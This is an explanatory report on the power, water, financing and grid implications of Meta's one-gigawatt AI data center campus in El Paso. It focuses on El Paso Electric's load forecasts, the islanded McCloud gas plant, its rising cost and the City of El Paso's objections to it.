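# Power, water and local impact of Meta's one-gigawatt data center campus in El Paso, Texas

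## The campus, its owners and the two local utilities

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is building a data center campus in the desert of Northeast El Paso, in the far western corner of Texas. A data center houses computer servers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Meta intends to use the campus mainly for artificial intelligence and plans a capacity of one gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts. The Texas Tribune reported that the campus would be the largest power user in El Paso. El Paso Electric, a private company with a local monopoly, will sell electricity to the campus. City-owned El Paso Water will supply its water and take away its wastewater.

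### The site and the timetable

The site covers about 1,039 acres, or 1.6 square miles, of formerly vacant city land. It lies north of Stan Roberts Sr. Avenue and west of US Highway 54, according to the City of El Paso's *312 Agreement Notice*, which concerns the project's tax abatement. State Line Road is on the far side, close to the New Mexico border. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta behind 1000 acre campus proposal in El Paso, Texas* put the purchase price at around $8.5 million, or a little over $8,000 an acre.

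Meta bought the land through Wurldwide LLC, which Good Jobs First, a group that tracks public subsidies, lists as a Meta subsidiary. The connection became public at a December 2023 city council meeting, where the council approved incentives for the project. The City of El Paso's *380 Economic Development Program Agreement*, one of the contracts from that month, gave Wurldwide five years to start clearing the land and seven years from the first building footings to obtain an occupancy certificate. Wurldwide kept the right to build nothing, but it would lose some or all of its tax grants if it missed a deadline.

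Meta broke ground almost two years later, in October 2025. KVIA, a local television station, reported that this was the first time Meta's representatives had publicly announced the project. A month earlier, officials in neighboring Doña Ana County, New Mexico, had approved a separate $165 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle, which is easy to confuse with Meta's in coverage of the region.

At the groundbreaking, Meta said the site "can scale to 1GW", and on March 26, 2026 it made one gigawatt the official plan. Cleanview, a data vendor, reports that Meta filed plans the next month for 12 more buildings and six substations, which change the voltage of incoming power. Cleanview gives the size of those buildings as 25.9 million square feet, but that figure may include land as well as floor space, because single-story buildings of that size would cover more than half the site.

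Meta (2026) and its new co-owner, the investment firm BlackRock, announced that more than 2,300 workers were on the site by late July 2026. The two companies expect to start bringing computing capacity online in 2028. The McCloud gas plant beside the campus, which state regulators approved on December 3, 2026, should start before then. Walton (2026), in *Texas PUC approves El Paso Electric's $500M gas plant to serve Meta*, gives its starting date as 2027.

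### What the investment figures count

Four cost figures for the campus have circulated since 2023. They differ in scope, so the rise from the first to the last does not only reflect a growing budget.

| Date | Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | At least $800 million | Spending that qualifies a first phase for tax grants | City of El Paso |
| October 2025 | More than $1.5 billion | The first facilities on the site | Meta |
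| March 2026 | More than $10 billion | Meta's investment in the full one-gigawatt campus | Meta |
| July 2026 | About $14 billion | Buildings and long-lived infrastructure for the whole campus | Meta |

Wurldwide could count land, construction, legal fees, financing costs and taxable equipment, which would include servers, toward the $800 million threshold. The agreement allowed up to five phases, each of which had to reach $800 million to earn its own grants, so five phases would have meant at least $4 billion. In the City of El Paso's *Meta Takes Major Steps Toward Building Hyperscale Data Center in El Paso* (2023), city and county officials described the project as "an estimated $800 million investment" and did not mention phases in that description. Some of the project's apparent growth since then comes from comparing one phase with a whole campus.

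The next figure, $1.5 billion, also covered only the start of the project, which Meta's *Breaking Ground on Our New AI-Optimized Data Center in El Paso* (2025) called the "initial phase". Meta amended the post on the day of publication to make clear that the job numbers also referred to that phase. According to a news report by Wang, the $1.5 billion was Meta's own money. The March 2026 figure of $10 billion was the first to cover the full gigawatt, but Meta did not break it down into buildings, equipment and other spending.

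The $14 billion figure is the most clearly defined of the four. It is the total development cost of the buildings and the "long-lived power, cooling, and connectivity infrastructure". That description does not include servers or AI chips, which are expensive and which companies replace far more often than buildings, so the full cost of a working campus is probably well above $14 billion.

Meta's July announcement repeated the $10 billion figure as an investment "from Meta", which is hard to reconcile with the company's one-fifth share of the $14 billion, or $2.8 billion. Either the $10 billion includes things outside the venture, such as servers, or Meta carried over a figure from before BlackRock joined. Meta did not explain the difference. Any comparison of the investment with the project's power and water demands depends on which total is used.

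### Who owns the campus and who holds the contracts

Under the July 2026 deal, funds that BlackRock manages own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%, and each side pays its share of the development costs. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction worth about $2.3 billion, and BlackRock contributed about $4.9 billion in cash. Meta then took back about $1 billion, which left the two contributions at roughly the agreed four to one. Meta leases the entire campus from the venture and manages both the construction and the property. The leases initially run for four years, and four options to extend could bring the total to 20. Proximo's *BlackRock closes $12.5bn US data centre bond* (2026) identifies the borrower in the financing as Sopaipilla Investor, a BlackRock company. *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the arrangement keeps most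 of the cost off Meta's books, which show rent instead. Meta could leave before the 20 years are up, but it has guaranteed part of the property's value and must pay the difference if that value falls below a set level and certain conditions hold.

Public records do not make clear who now holds the electricity and water contracts. The 2023 city agreement refers to a water and wastewater contract between Wurldwide and El Paso Water. *City Opposes Proposed McCloud Generation CCN* (2026), a June press release from the City of El Paso, still called the gas plant's customer "the Wurldwide (Meta) data center". When Meta and BlackRock announced their venture a month later, they described the ownership, leases and debt but did not mention the utility contracts.

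Three outcomes seem possible: Wurldwide kept the contracts as Meta's subsidiary, another Meta company took them over as tenant, or they passed to the venture. The terms of the city agreement allow all three. Wurldwide can transfer its rights and duties to a later owner or tenant of the land by written notice, without the city's consent, and is then released from the duties it transferred. It can also sell the land, lease it back and keep the agreement. But those clauses govern the tax grants, and the electricity and water contracts have their own terms. To know which company owes a payment or must respect a limit, a reader would need the current version of each contract and any notice of transfer.

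### The utilities and the officials who oversee them

El Paso Electric generates power, carries it over its own lines and sells it to customers in El Paso and part of southern New Mexico. *El Paso Electric Company*, a Fitch Ratings credit report, describes the utility as "vertically integrated", the industry term for a company that does all three. The Infrastructure Investments Fund, which J.P. Morgan advises, bought the utility for $4.3 billion in 2020 and still owns it.

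El Paso Electric's customers cannot switch to a rival, so the utility must serve those in its territory who ask and charge them rates that regulators have approved. The company has cited this duty to explain its work for Meta. In a statement quoted in Inside Climate News' *Meta Wants Data Center in Sunny El Paso*, spokesperson Jacob Reyes said the utility must "reliably serve every customer who requests service". The duty requires the utility to serve the campus, but does not determine which power source to use or how to divide the bill.

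A Texas utility needs a certificate of convenience and necessity from the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUC) in Austin before it builds a power plant. The commission also has the final say on El Paso Electric's Texas rates, which it decides in a "rate case". The utility files for new rates, other parties can contest the request, an administrative law judge hears the evidence and proposes a decision, and the commissioners then rule. The City of El Paso (2026) regularly takes part on behalf of residents and businesses, and says its involvement in six earlier cases brought ratepayers about $189 million in relief. In the latest case, the judge held the hearing in August 2025 and recommended reductions that December.

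El Paso Electric is regulated in both Texas and New Mexico, so neither state's commission oversees its whole system. In July 2026 the utility applied to the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission for permission to build a high-voltage line about 14.4 miles long, according to the commission's *Notice to El Paso Electric Company's Customers* (2026). The utility gave grid reliability as the reason.

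El Paso Water is governed by a local body, the Public Service Board, which sets its rates, whereas a dispute over the campus's electricity rates can end up before state commissioners in Austin. El Paso Water says in its *Meta Water Service Questions and Answers* that Meta will pay the same rates as every other customer in the "Very Large Water User" class, with no discount.

### Why El Paso lies outside ERCOT

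El Paso Electric belongs to the grid that covers the western United States. Most of Texas has its own grid, operated by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). The separation goes back to the 1930s, when the federal government began to regulate power sales between states, and many Texas utilities avoided most federal regulation by keeping their lines inside the state. Doing the same made little sense for El Paso, which is closer to Phoenix than to Dallas. El Paso Electric has customers in two states and lines that run west.

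In most of the ERCOT area, homes and businesses have been able to choose their electricity retailer since 2002, and independent companies build power plants at their own risk. A large customer in El Paso has no such choice, because a single regulated utility plans the supply. If the utility builds a plant for one customer and that customer later leaves, regulators have to decide whether the remaining ratepayers should cover any of the unpaid cost. Much of the dispute over the campus is about this risk to ratepayers.

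The second difference concerns state law. Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 to deal with the rush of data centers. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* explains that legislators wrote the law for large users joining the ERCOT grid. In July 2026, in the first case under the law about a data center paired with its own power plant, the PUC ruled that such a site may have to cut its use in a grid emergency by more than the paired plant can produce. The El Paso campus will also have a gas plant next door, but the same duty may not apply there. Each provision of the law has to be checked separately, because rules that depend on ERCOT's grid have no obvious application in El Paso, while rules that bind the PUC or utilities across Texas might still apply.

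The same caution applies to Governor Greg Abbott's data center standards. Abbott addressed his directive to both the PUC and ERCOT, and Lopez (2026), in *Meta commits to Texas data center standards*, reported in August that Abbott said Meta would comply. Meta's commitment does not show that a regulator could enforce every one of those standards in El Paso.

### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and load factor

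This report uses megawatts for how fast a site uses electricity and megawatt-hours for the total amount it uses. A site that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 100 megawatt-hours in an hour and 2,400 in a day.

"Peak load" is the highest draw over some period. Suppose a data center draws 100 megawatts for 18 hours of the day and 60 megawatts for the other six. Its peak is 100 megawatts and its total for the day is:

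(100 × 18) + (60 × 6) = 2,160 megawatt-hours

Dividing that by 24 hours gives an average draw of 90 megawatts. The load factor, which is the average divided by the peak, is therefore 90%.

A residential district might also peak at 100 megawatts, on a hot evening when everyone has the air conditioning on, but average only 50 over the day. Its load factor would be 50%, and it would use 1,200 megawatt-hours that day. The utility needs enough plants and wires to deliver 100 megawatts in both cases, but with the data center it can spread the cost of that equipment over almost twice as much electricity. This is why utilities tend to like customers with a high load factor. The drawback is that such a customer needs nearly as much power at three in the morning as at three in the afternoon, so the plants that serve it run with few breaks.

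Meta's one gigawatt figure is a capacity. Proximo's *BlackRock, Meta prep $12.3bn Texas DC project bond* (2026) lists the campus at 960 megawatts, so one gigawatt may be a rounded number. Calculating a year's electricity use also requires the load factor and the date by which each part of the campus will be running. The year's use is needed to work out how much fuel a gas plant would burn, or how much renewable energy Meta would have to buy to match it.

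## How much electricity the campus needs and how the grid is to supply it

### From 100 megawatts to one gigawatt

El Paso Electric's forecast for the campus has grown roughly tenfold since 2024. In August of that year, the utility asked the Public Utility Commission of Texas to approve a special rate for Wurldwide's data center. According to the commission's *Proposed Order* (2025), the utility expected a peak of over 100 megawatts and a yearly load factor of over 90%.

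Wurldwide originally requested 220 megawatts, and the PUC approved the special rate on that basis, according to Argus Media's *Meta funds El Paso nat gas plant as interim power fix* (2026). This is consistent with the earlier figure of over 100 megawatts. According to Perez's *El Paso Electric proposes $473 million gas plant to power Meta* (2026), the 220 megawatts was the need of "Region 1", the first phase of the campus, and the utility had already planned to supply it.

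Meta then decided to proceed with a second phase, Region 2, sooner than planned. El Paso Electric now told the PUC to expect more than 440 megawatts by 2027 and potentially one gigawatt by 2029. The table converts each forecast into annual electricity use, assuming that the 90% load factor holds at every size. It also compares each forecast with El Paso Electric's record demand of about 2,300 megawatts.

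| Forecast | Peak load (MW) | Electricity per year (million MWh) | Share of the utility's record peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 rate application | 100 | 0.8 | 4% |
| Region 1 | 220 | 1.7 | 10% |
| By 2027 | 440 | 3.5 | 19% |
| Possibly by 2029 | 1,000 | 7.9 | 43% |

The last row works out as follows:

1,000 MW × 90% × 8,760 hours = 7,884,000 megawatt-hours

The load factor is the least certain figure in this calculation, because El Paso Electric estimated it for a much smaller data center. At a load factor of 80%, the full campus would use about 7.0 million megawatt-hours a year.

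El Paso Electric's forecast of 440 megawatts for 2027 looks early, because Meta and BlackRock now expect the first computing capacity in 2028. Either Meta wants the power available well before its servers need it, or the schedule has slipped since the utility made the forecast.

### The campus compared with the rest of the system

The Texas Tribune reported in spring 2026 that El Paso Electric had about 2.9 gigawatts of generating capacity. Its record demand was just over 2.3 gigawatts, in the summer of 2023. At full size, the one-gigawatt campus would need more than a third of the capacity the utility had before it started building for Meta.

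The comparison is more lopsided for energy than for peak demand, because the campus has a much higher load factor than most customers. A rough estimate of the utility's yearly sales shows the difference. If its customers average half of the record peak, which is plausible for a hot city with a lot of air conditioning, they use:

2,300 MW × 50% × 8,760 hours = about 10 million megawatt-hours

On that assumption, the campus would use almost 80% as much electricity as El Paso Electric's 460,000 existing customers combined. If those customers had a load factor of 60%, the figure would fall to about 65%. Either way, the utility would have to run its plants, or buy power, for many more hours than it does now.

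### Why the existing system cannot serve the campus in time

Most of the 600 megawatts between the 2.9 gigawatts of capacity and the 2.3-gigawatt peak is not really spare, though the full amount would be enough for the forecast 2027 load. A utility keeps a reserve above its expected peak in case a plant fails or the weather is hotter than forecast. *Direct Testimony of Tsungirirai Gotora* (Gotora, 2025), an analysis by a member of the PUC's staff, gave El Paso Electric's reserve target as 10.1% through 2029 and 12.9% from 2030. At a peak of 2,300 megawatts, the lower target requires a reserve of about 230 megawatts.

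Solar accounts for much of the rest. El Paso Electric's *System Expansion Plan 2027-2036* (2026), the utility's yearly study of what the grid will need, lists solar plants already in service with a total rated capacity of about 820 megawatts. Solar output fades in the evening, when air conditioners are still running, and the campus would need power all night. Planners therefore count only part of a solar plant's rating toward meeting peak demand.

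El Paso Electric was short of capacity even before Meta enlarged its request. In a January 2025 application, it forecast a shortfall of 405 megawatts in 2027 and 672 megawatts in 2029 if it added nothing new. Gotora agreed that the utility had shown a need for more capacity. The utility also plans to retire three old gas units at its Newman power station, one in December 2027 and two in 2031, which would remove 301 megawatts in all.

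Imported power can meet only part of the need, because the lines into the area have limited capacity. El Paso Electric assumed imports of 747 megawatts in every case it modeled for the expansion plan, and many of the plan's projects are meant to raise the import limit. New lines and large plants take years to build, and the campus is growing too quickly to wait for them, so the McCloud gas plant is to serve it during the bridge period. After that, the plant could connect to the grid, as Walton reported.

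### New substations and lines

The permanent connection centers on three substations with McCloud in their names. The 2024 rate application involved only one new substation, which El Paso Electric would build and own next to the data center. The June 2026 expansion plan contains many more projects. Its highest-voltage lines, at 345 kilovolts, carry bulk power across the region, and its 115-kilovolt lines distribute that power around El Paso.

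| Project | Planned date | El Paso Electric's reason |
|---|---|---|
| McCloud East substation, 115 kV | January 2026 | Expected load growth |
| Higher-capacity wires on the 115 kV line through McCloud East | January 2027 | New generation and large load growth in Northeast El Paso |
| McCloud Central and McCloud West substations, 345 kV | January 2028 | Large load growth in Northeast El Paso |
| Voltage-control equipment at McCloud Central | May 2028 | Steadier voltage in the Northeast |
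| Afton North, Airport and Vado substations and the lines between them, 345 kV | May 2028 | More imports, and load growth near Las Cruces, New Mexico |
| Line from McCloud Central to Pine, 345 kV | May 2029 | Development and commercial growth in Northeast El Paso |
| Line from McCloud West to Vado, 345 kV | May 2030 | Commercial and industrial growth in Northeast El Paso, and more imports |

McCloud Central and McCloud West will each cut into an existing 345-kilovolt line, so the campus area will have access to bulk power before either of the two long new lines is ready. Each new line will be able to carry at least 2,320 megavolt-amperes (roughly equivalent to megawatts here), more than twice what the campus needs. The second line is needed because the utility must plan for the loss of any single line or transformer without overloading the others, known as the "N-1" rule. If one line into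 the area fails, the others have to take over its share immediately.

El Paso Electric does not name Meta or the campus when it describes these projects. The evidence linking them to the campus is the shared name, the location, the dates and the phrase "large load growth". This evidence is strongest for the three substations and weaker for the line to Vado, which would also help bring power from the west to other customers. The projects around Afton and Las Cruces serve the whole system, although the campus would also benefit from the extra imports.

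The lack of a named customer affects who pays. In the 2025 settlement on Wurldwide's rate, El Paso Electric agreed to keep any "dedicated incremental costs" of serving the data center out of two surcharges that recover the cost of new grid equipment and power plants from ratepayers. The cost of a substation that serves only the campus clearly fits that description, but the cost of a line that also serves the wider system is harder to classify, and the expansion plan does not divide it between Meta and other customers.

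El Paso Electric says the dates show when each project is needed in its models, which may differ from when construction will finish. At least one date is already uncertain. The expansion plan lists the Vado transformers for May 2028, but a progress report published by WECC, the body responsible for reliability on the western grid, lists them for May 2029. The utility updates the plan every year, so readers can check for delays by comparing the McCloud entries in the next edition with those above.

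### New power plants and batteries

In July 2025 El Paso Electric asked developers and its own staff to propose new sources of power. Its *2025 All-Source Request for Proposals* (2025) set out two separate needs. The first was a baseline of 650 megawatts in 2027, rising to 850 in 2031, to keep up with ordinary growth in Texas and New Mexico. The second was up to 1,650 megawatts for "potential large load customers", whom the utility did not name. Meta is an obvious candidate, but it may not be the only one. The Army has proposed a three-gigawatt data center at nearby Fort Bliss, though as of spring 2026 it had not asked El Paso Electric for service.

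The utility received 101 proposals and chose nine, with a combined rating of 1,632 megawatts. El Paso Electric's *Application to Amend Its Certificate of Convenience and Necessity*, filed on April 30, 2026, gives their status at that point. Three had reached the PUC:

- Copperhead, in the city of El Paso: 200 megawatts of solar and 200 megawatts of batteries, due in 2028.
- Black Mountain, near Afton, New Mexico: 100 megawatts of solar and 50 megawatts of batteries, due in 2028.
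- The Felina battery project: 150 megawatts, due in 2027.

The other six, totaling 932 megawatts, were still in contract negotiations. They include the only two gas projects on the list, one of 450 megawatts for 2029 and one of 162 megawatts for 2030. The utility put both gas projects in a second group that it may still drop, depending on the negotiations.

Copperhead and Black Mountain would together cost about $872 million before federal tax credits. El Paso Electric justified them by overall growth in demand from its Texas customers and plans to recover their cost through rates that affect all its customers. Meta's campus is part of that growth, but nothing in the application reserves either project for it. Calling them Meta's solar farms would be accurate only if a contract tied them to the campus.

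They would also supply only a small part of the campus's electricity. If the panels produce 30% of their rating on average, a reasonable assumption for the desert, their combined 300 megawatts would generate about 790,000 megawatt-hours a year, a tenth of what the full campus would need. Copperhead's batteries can run at full power for four hours, so they store 800 megawatt-hours. That equals about 53 minutes of the campus's use at an average draw of 900 megawatts.

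Black Mountain also depends on new lines. The project will connect to a 345-kilovolt line between Afton North and Vado, which the utility describes as "existing" in its application to the PUC but lists as new, and due in May 2028, in the expansion plan from six weeks later. In its *Application for Determination of Right-of-Way Width*, El Paso Electric also asks New Mexico regulators to approve the right-of-way for another line, which it says is meant to deliver Black Mountain's power. If the lines are delayed, the solar plant could be finished but unable to deliver its full output.

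A separate project next to the Newman power station, with 100 megawatts of solar and 100 megawatts of batteries, resulted from an earlier request for proposals in 2023. El Paso Electric intended it for Texas customers in general. Gotora recommended approving the solar part with conditions but rejecting the battery, because the utility had not modeled the cost of charging it from the grid.

The utility's plans for the 2030s are less specific. It assumes in its expansion plan that it will add 488 megawatts of gas turbines and 655 megawatts of batteries by May 2030, at sites it has not yet chosen. It based these figures on a forecast from September 2025, before it selected the nine bids, so the plan and the bids probably include some of the same capacity, and adding them together would overstate the supply. The turbines and batteries would also arrive a year after the campus could reach one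 gigawatt.

The utility's 20-year resource plan, which New Mexico regulators have accepted, also includes replacing the Eddy Tie, a 1980s converter station that can pass 200 megawatts between the western and eastern grids. El Paso Electric's *Application for Approval of Certificate of Public Convenience and Necessity* (2026) puts the cost at about $289 million and the opening date at summer 2031. The utility owns two-thirds of the present station and would own all of the new one, so its share of the capacity would rise by about 67 megawatts. It based the request on the age of the equipment and the reliability of the whole system. The new station would open too late to help with the campus's early growth.

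### The gap between 586 megawatts and one gigawatt

Only two sources of supply are clearly committed to the campus: the 220 megawatts that El Paso Electric planned to provide for Region 1 from its own system, and the 366-megawatt McCloud plant, which has PUC approval.

220 + 366 = 586 megawatts

1,000 − 586 = 414 megawatts still to find

The 586 megawatts would cover the 2027 forecast, with some margin for gas generators that are out of service, but not the 2029 forecast. The 450-megawatt gas project due in 2029 could fill the gap on its own, but the utility also needs new capacity for its other customers.

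By a rough count, supplying one gigawatt is possible on paper, with very little to spare. Leaving out solar, the nine bids add up to 1,257 megawatts of gas and batteries. Subtracting the 850 megawatts needed for the 2031 baseline leaves 407, almost exactly the gap. This depends on El Paso Electric completing all nine projects, on the McCloud plant staying in use after the bridge period and on no other large customer claiming a share. The count also includes batteries at their full rating, which overstates what they can supply to a customer that runs day and night. Solar would add some power, but less than its full rating.

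### If the forecast is wrong

Meta could need the power sooner than the grid can deliver it. If the campus reached one gigawatt in early 2029, the planned line to Pine would not yet be in service, and the line to Vado would be more than a year away. Meta would have to slow its expansion, or El Paso Electric would need more temporary generation, which would require another PUC approval if the utility built it. The McCloud plant exists because the utility already faced this problem once, with Region 2.

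A delay to the campus would be easier to handle. The utility reserved the right to buy less than it requested in 2025, and it could still drop the two large gas projects while contracts remain unsigned. Once it has signed contracts and ordered equipment, a delay would leave it with plants and substations that earn less than planned. If the McCloud plant starts in 2027 and serves only the campus for the full five years, this bridge period ends in 2032, about two years after the last McCloud line is due. If that line is more than two years late, it is unclear what would supply the campus next.

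If most of the campus's load never came, other customers could eventually use some of what El Paso Electric had built. In its grid models, the utility added 100 megawatts of growth for each of the next five years. At that rate, growth would take four to five years to use the full capacity of a 450-megawatt gas plant, and someone would have to pay for the plant in the meantime. The lines to Vado and Pine would still be of some use for importing power and serving growth on the east side of the city. The McCloud substations would be the hardest to put to other use, because the utility placed them in Northeast El Paso to serve a large load there.

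## The gas plant that will power the campus first

The purpose of the McCloud plant is to supply Region 2, the second phase of the campus, sooner than El Paso Electric's grid can. It will have 813 small gas generators, each with a peak output of 450 kilowatts:

813 × 450 kW = 365,850 kW, or about 366 megawatts

Enchanted Rock, a Houston company that provides gas-powered backup systems, will build and operate the plant. According to *El Paso Electric proposes $473 million gas plant* (Perez, 2026), it will occupy 31 acres beside the campus, which works out to 26 generators per acre. El Paso Electric will initially pay for construction with cash, equity and debt, and plans to recover the cost from Meta through a special rate.

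### How the plant works

Pipelines connect El Paso to the Permian Basin, an oil and gas region about 200 miles to the east, as Inside Climate News noted. At McCloud, the gas will fuel piston engines that work much like a truck's. Each engine turns a generator, and the plant will send the generators' combined output to the campus next door. The generators run without water, according to Transformers Magazine's *$500 M gas-powered plant for $10 B data centre*.

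During the bridge period, which can last up to five years, the plant will be islanded, meaning it will have no connection to the wider grid. Its output will therefore have to match the demand of the buildings it serves from second to second. On the western grid, hundreds of power plants share that job, and the others can usually make up for one that fails, but McCloud will have only its own engines. If they fall short even briefly, the generators will slow down, and protective equipment may cut off part of the campus to keep the rest running.

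One advantage of small engines is that when demand drops, the operator can switch some off and keep the others near full output, where they use fuel most efficiently. Another is that when one breaks down, the others can keep running. If each engine were out of service 5% of the time and breakdowns were unrelated, an average of 772 of the 813 engines would be ready to run, and the plant could almost always produce between about 339 and 356 megawatts. El Paso Electric's Newman 6, a gas turbine that started operating in 2023, produces 228 megawatts from a single machine. With the same 5% outage rate, it would produce nothing for about 18 days a year.

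The 5% figure is only an illustration, and some failures would affect many engines at once. All 813 depend on the gas supply, so a break in the pipeline could stop the whole plant. A second gas connection or stored fuel would help, but it is unclear whether the plant will have either. A fault in the control system could also stop the whole plant, and a defective part could turn up in hundreds of identical engines. Adding more engines does not protect against any of these problems.

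### How 366 megawatts fits a forecast of more than 440

El Paso Electric's forecast of more than 440 megawatts by 2027 includes the 220 megawatts that its existing system is to provide for Region 1. Kelly Tomblin, El Paso Electric's chief executive, said that Meta would "fund the next 220 through new energy infrastructure", as Cleanview's *Meta El Paso (McCloud)* quotes her. That leaves McCloud with a load of roughly 220 megawatts to begin with:

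220 MW ÷ 0.45 MW = 489 generators

813 − 489 = 324 generators to spare

The spare generators total 146 megawatts, or 66% of the load. This is far more than the reserve of about 10% that El Paso Electric aims for on its main system, but a plant isolated from the grid needs a larger margin because it cannot draw power from neighboring systems. Engines that run day and night also need regular stops for maintenance. El Paso Electric may intend some of the margin for growth, since Meta plans to keep adding servers.

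Growth in the campus's demand would use up the backup generators. At 300 megawatts, the plant would need 667 generators and have 146 left. At 350 megawatts, it would need 778, more than the 772 available on an average day in the example above. While the plant is islanded, the campus therefore could not safely use the combined 586 megawatts of McCloud and the existing system.

The separation from the grid probably also means the campus will need two electrical systems, one for each source. Surplus power at McCloud would not help Region 1 during a grid failure unless Meta could switch buildings from one system to the other.

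### The construction schedule

Cleanview reported that satellite images from May 2026 showed foundations for three data center buildings but no power generation equipment. The plant is planned to start in 2027. Enchanted Rock will have to install an average of about 15 generators a week to finish all 813 between the plant's approval in December 2026 and the end of 2027.

Enchanted Rock could start the generators in groups as it installs them, so the plant could supply power before it is complete. Fewer than 500 generators would meet the expected load of 220 megawatts, though with little backup. The number of generators in service is a better measure of progress than an announcement that the plant has "started", which could refer to only the first group.

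### The rise in cost from $473 million

El Paso Electric's first public estimate, in an application it filed in December 2025, was $473 million. By June 2026 the City of El Paso was using a figure of $551.8 million, an increase of 17%. Dividing each figure by the plant's capacity gives the cost per kilowatt:

$473 million ÷ 366,000 kW = about $1,290 per kilowatt

$551.8 million ÷ 366,000 kW = about $1,510 per kilowatt

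Both cost figures are for 366 megawatts, so a bigger plant cannot explain the increase. Argus Media reported that El Paso Electric amended its application after Meta decided to expand the campus to one gigawatt. The reason for the higher cost is unclear. Equipment prices may have risen, or the later figure may include financing or connections that the earlier one left out.

The second explanation is plausible because the estimates did not rise steadily. Lopez (2026) reports in *Hearings begin on El Paso Electric's proposed power plant* that the utility still put the cost at "almost $500 million" in July, three weeks after the city published the higher figure. Suarez (2026), in *El Paso Electric's application for natural gas plant clears first hurdle*, gave $550 million in September, but Walton (2026), in *Texas PUC approves El Paso Electric’s $500M gas plant*, gave $500 million again in December.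 An itemized estimate would show whether the plant became more expensive or the estimates included different costs.

McCloud's final cost could be higher still. El Paso Electric expected to spend $141.2 million on Newman 6 when regulators approved that unit in 2020. Three years later, the utility's estimate had risen 26% to more than $178.7 million, El Paso Matters (2023) reported. Perez puts the cost of Newman 6 at $217 million, though that figure may cover more than the earlier ones. A 26% overrun would bring McCloud's cost to about $695 million.

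### The alternatives

El Paso Electric could have supplied Region 2 in several other ways. The table compares them for a peak load of 220 megawatts.

| Option | Earliest supply | Land near the campus | Construction cost | Fuel efficiency | Working life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the grid | 2028 to 2030, as new lines and plants open | Mainly substations | A share of the grid expansion | Depends on the plants in use | Decades for most equipment |
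| Solar with batteries | Around 2028 | 3,300 to 4,600 acres | About $1.9 billion before tax credits | No fuel | About 30 years for panels, less for batteries |
| Large gas turbines | Late 2028 | Probably tens of acres | $950 per kilowatt for Newman 6 | About 35%, or over 50% with a steam turbine added | Often 30 years or more |
| Small engines (McCloud) | 2027 | 31 acres | About $1,500 per kilowatt | Lower than turbines, according to the city | Shorter than turbines, according to the city |

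Waiting for the grid would have avoided a separate power plant, but it would have delayed Region 2 until enough of the new substations, lines and power plants were ready.

**Solar with batteries** could "theoretically" have supplied the power, El Paso Electric said in its application, but would have needed thousands of acres next to the campus. That land estimate looks right. At a load factor of 90%, Region 2 would use an average of 198 megawatts. If solar panels produce 30% of their rating on average, meeting that demand would take 660 megawatts of panels. A megawatt of panels usually occupies five to seven acres, so the solar farm would be at least three times the size of the campus. Batteries would have to store about 2,800 megawatt-hours to cover a 14-hour night, three and a half times the storage planned for the utility's Copperhead project, and that would not be enough for a run of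 cloudy days.

The cost in the table is based on Copperhead and Black Mountain, which together have 300 megawatts of solar and cost $872 million with their batteries. At the same price per megawatt, 660 megawatts would cost about $1.9 billion. Savings on gas would offset part of that.

The panels would have to be next to the campus only if no grid could carry their power. El Paso Electric could build them elsewhere, but it would then need some of the same new lines the campus is waiting for. Land is a good reason not to run an islanded Region 2 on solar alone, but it does not rule out adding a smaller solar farm to McCloud so that the engines would burn less gas during the day.

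El Paso Electric said large gas turbines would have taken up to three years to obtain. Turbines ordered when the utility filed its application would have produced power by about the end of 2028. That is too late for a load that arrives in 2027, but the first computing capacity is now due in 2028, so turbines might have been only a few months late. The case for small engines depends heavily on how soon Region 2 needs its power, and the best evidence will be its electricity use in 2027 and 2028.

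McCloud's piston engines are clearly less efficient than a combined-cycle gas plant, but their efficiency could be close to that of a simple gas turbine. A simple turbine turns roughly 35% of the energy in its fuel into electricity. A combined-cycle plant, which also uses the hot exhaust to drive a steam turbine, can exceed 50%. Large piston engines reach about 41%, but engines as small as McCloud's usually do worse.

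El Paso Electric's own estimates show a larger cost advantage for turbines than this. Cleanview reports that the utility told regulators to expect an average cost of $41.70 per megawatt-hour from McCloud and $22.54 from Newman 6. At an average output of 198 megawatts, the difference is about $33 million a year. It is unclear which costs the two figures include, so fuel may explain only part of the gap.

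### The city's objections and the utility's answers

The City of El Paso joined the case in January 2026, when its mayor said that taking part did not mean opposing the plant. In June the city asked regulators to reject the application. It had hired an expert to examine the proposal, and it made five main criticisms in its testimony.

The city complained that El Paso Electric had chosen the plant "at the direction of Wurldwide" without seeking competitive bids. Jacob Reyes, a spokesperson for the utility, told Inside Climate News that the customer had "requested and is funding a natural gas resource as the fastest available option".

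The utility's experience with bidding partly supports this. Copperhead and Black Mountain, which El Paso Electric chose through its July 2025 request for proposals, are not due until the second quarter of 2028. A full round of bids for McCloud could have made a 2027 start impossible. But the utility could have asked a few other suppliers of small generators for prices, which takes much less time. Without a competing offer, it is hard to judge whether $551.8 million is a fair price even for this kind of plant.

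The city says El Paso Electric did not compare the plant's long-term costs and benefits, project the revenue it would need to recover, or estimate the effect on customers' rates. The utility says existing customers will pay nothing unless regulators later agree to connect the plant to the main system. Reyes told Perez that El Paso Electric would have to apply for that permission after the bridge period.

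On this reasoning, a study of the effect on rates could wait until after the plant is built. Regulators could then decide who pays for the plant, but they could no longer choose a cheaper design. El Paso Electric had already told them that it intends to seek the connection and include the plant's cost in its rates, so it had good reason to estimate the effect on rates before building.

The city compared McCloud with turbines in El Paso Electric's resource plan and found the turbines cheaper, more fuel efficient and longer lasting. The Newman 6 turbine cost about $950 per kilowatt, and McCloud costs almost 60% more for the same capacity. El Paso Electric's main defense is that turbines would arrive too late.

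The need for backup also narrows the price gap. One turbine the size of Newman 6 could carry Region 2's 220 megawatts, but an islanded campus would lose power whenever that turbine stopped, so it would need a second in reserve. Two turbines at the price of Newman 6 would cost $434 million, and McCloud costs 27% more. Demand from data centers has pushed up turbine prices since El Paso Electric ordered Newman 6, so the difference today could be smaller.

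Once McCloud is on the main grid, other power plants can provide backup, so having 813 separate engines becomes less valuable. The city's criticism is therefore strongest for the years after the bridge period, when the plant may still have much of its working life left.

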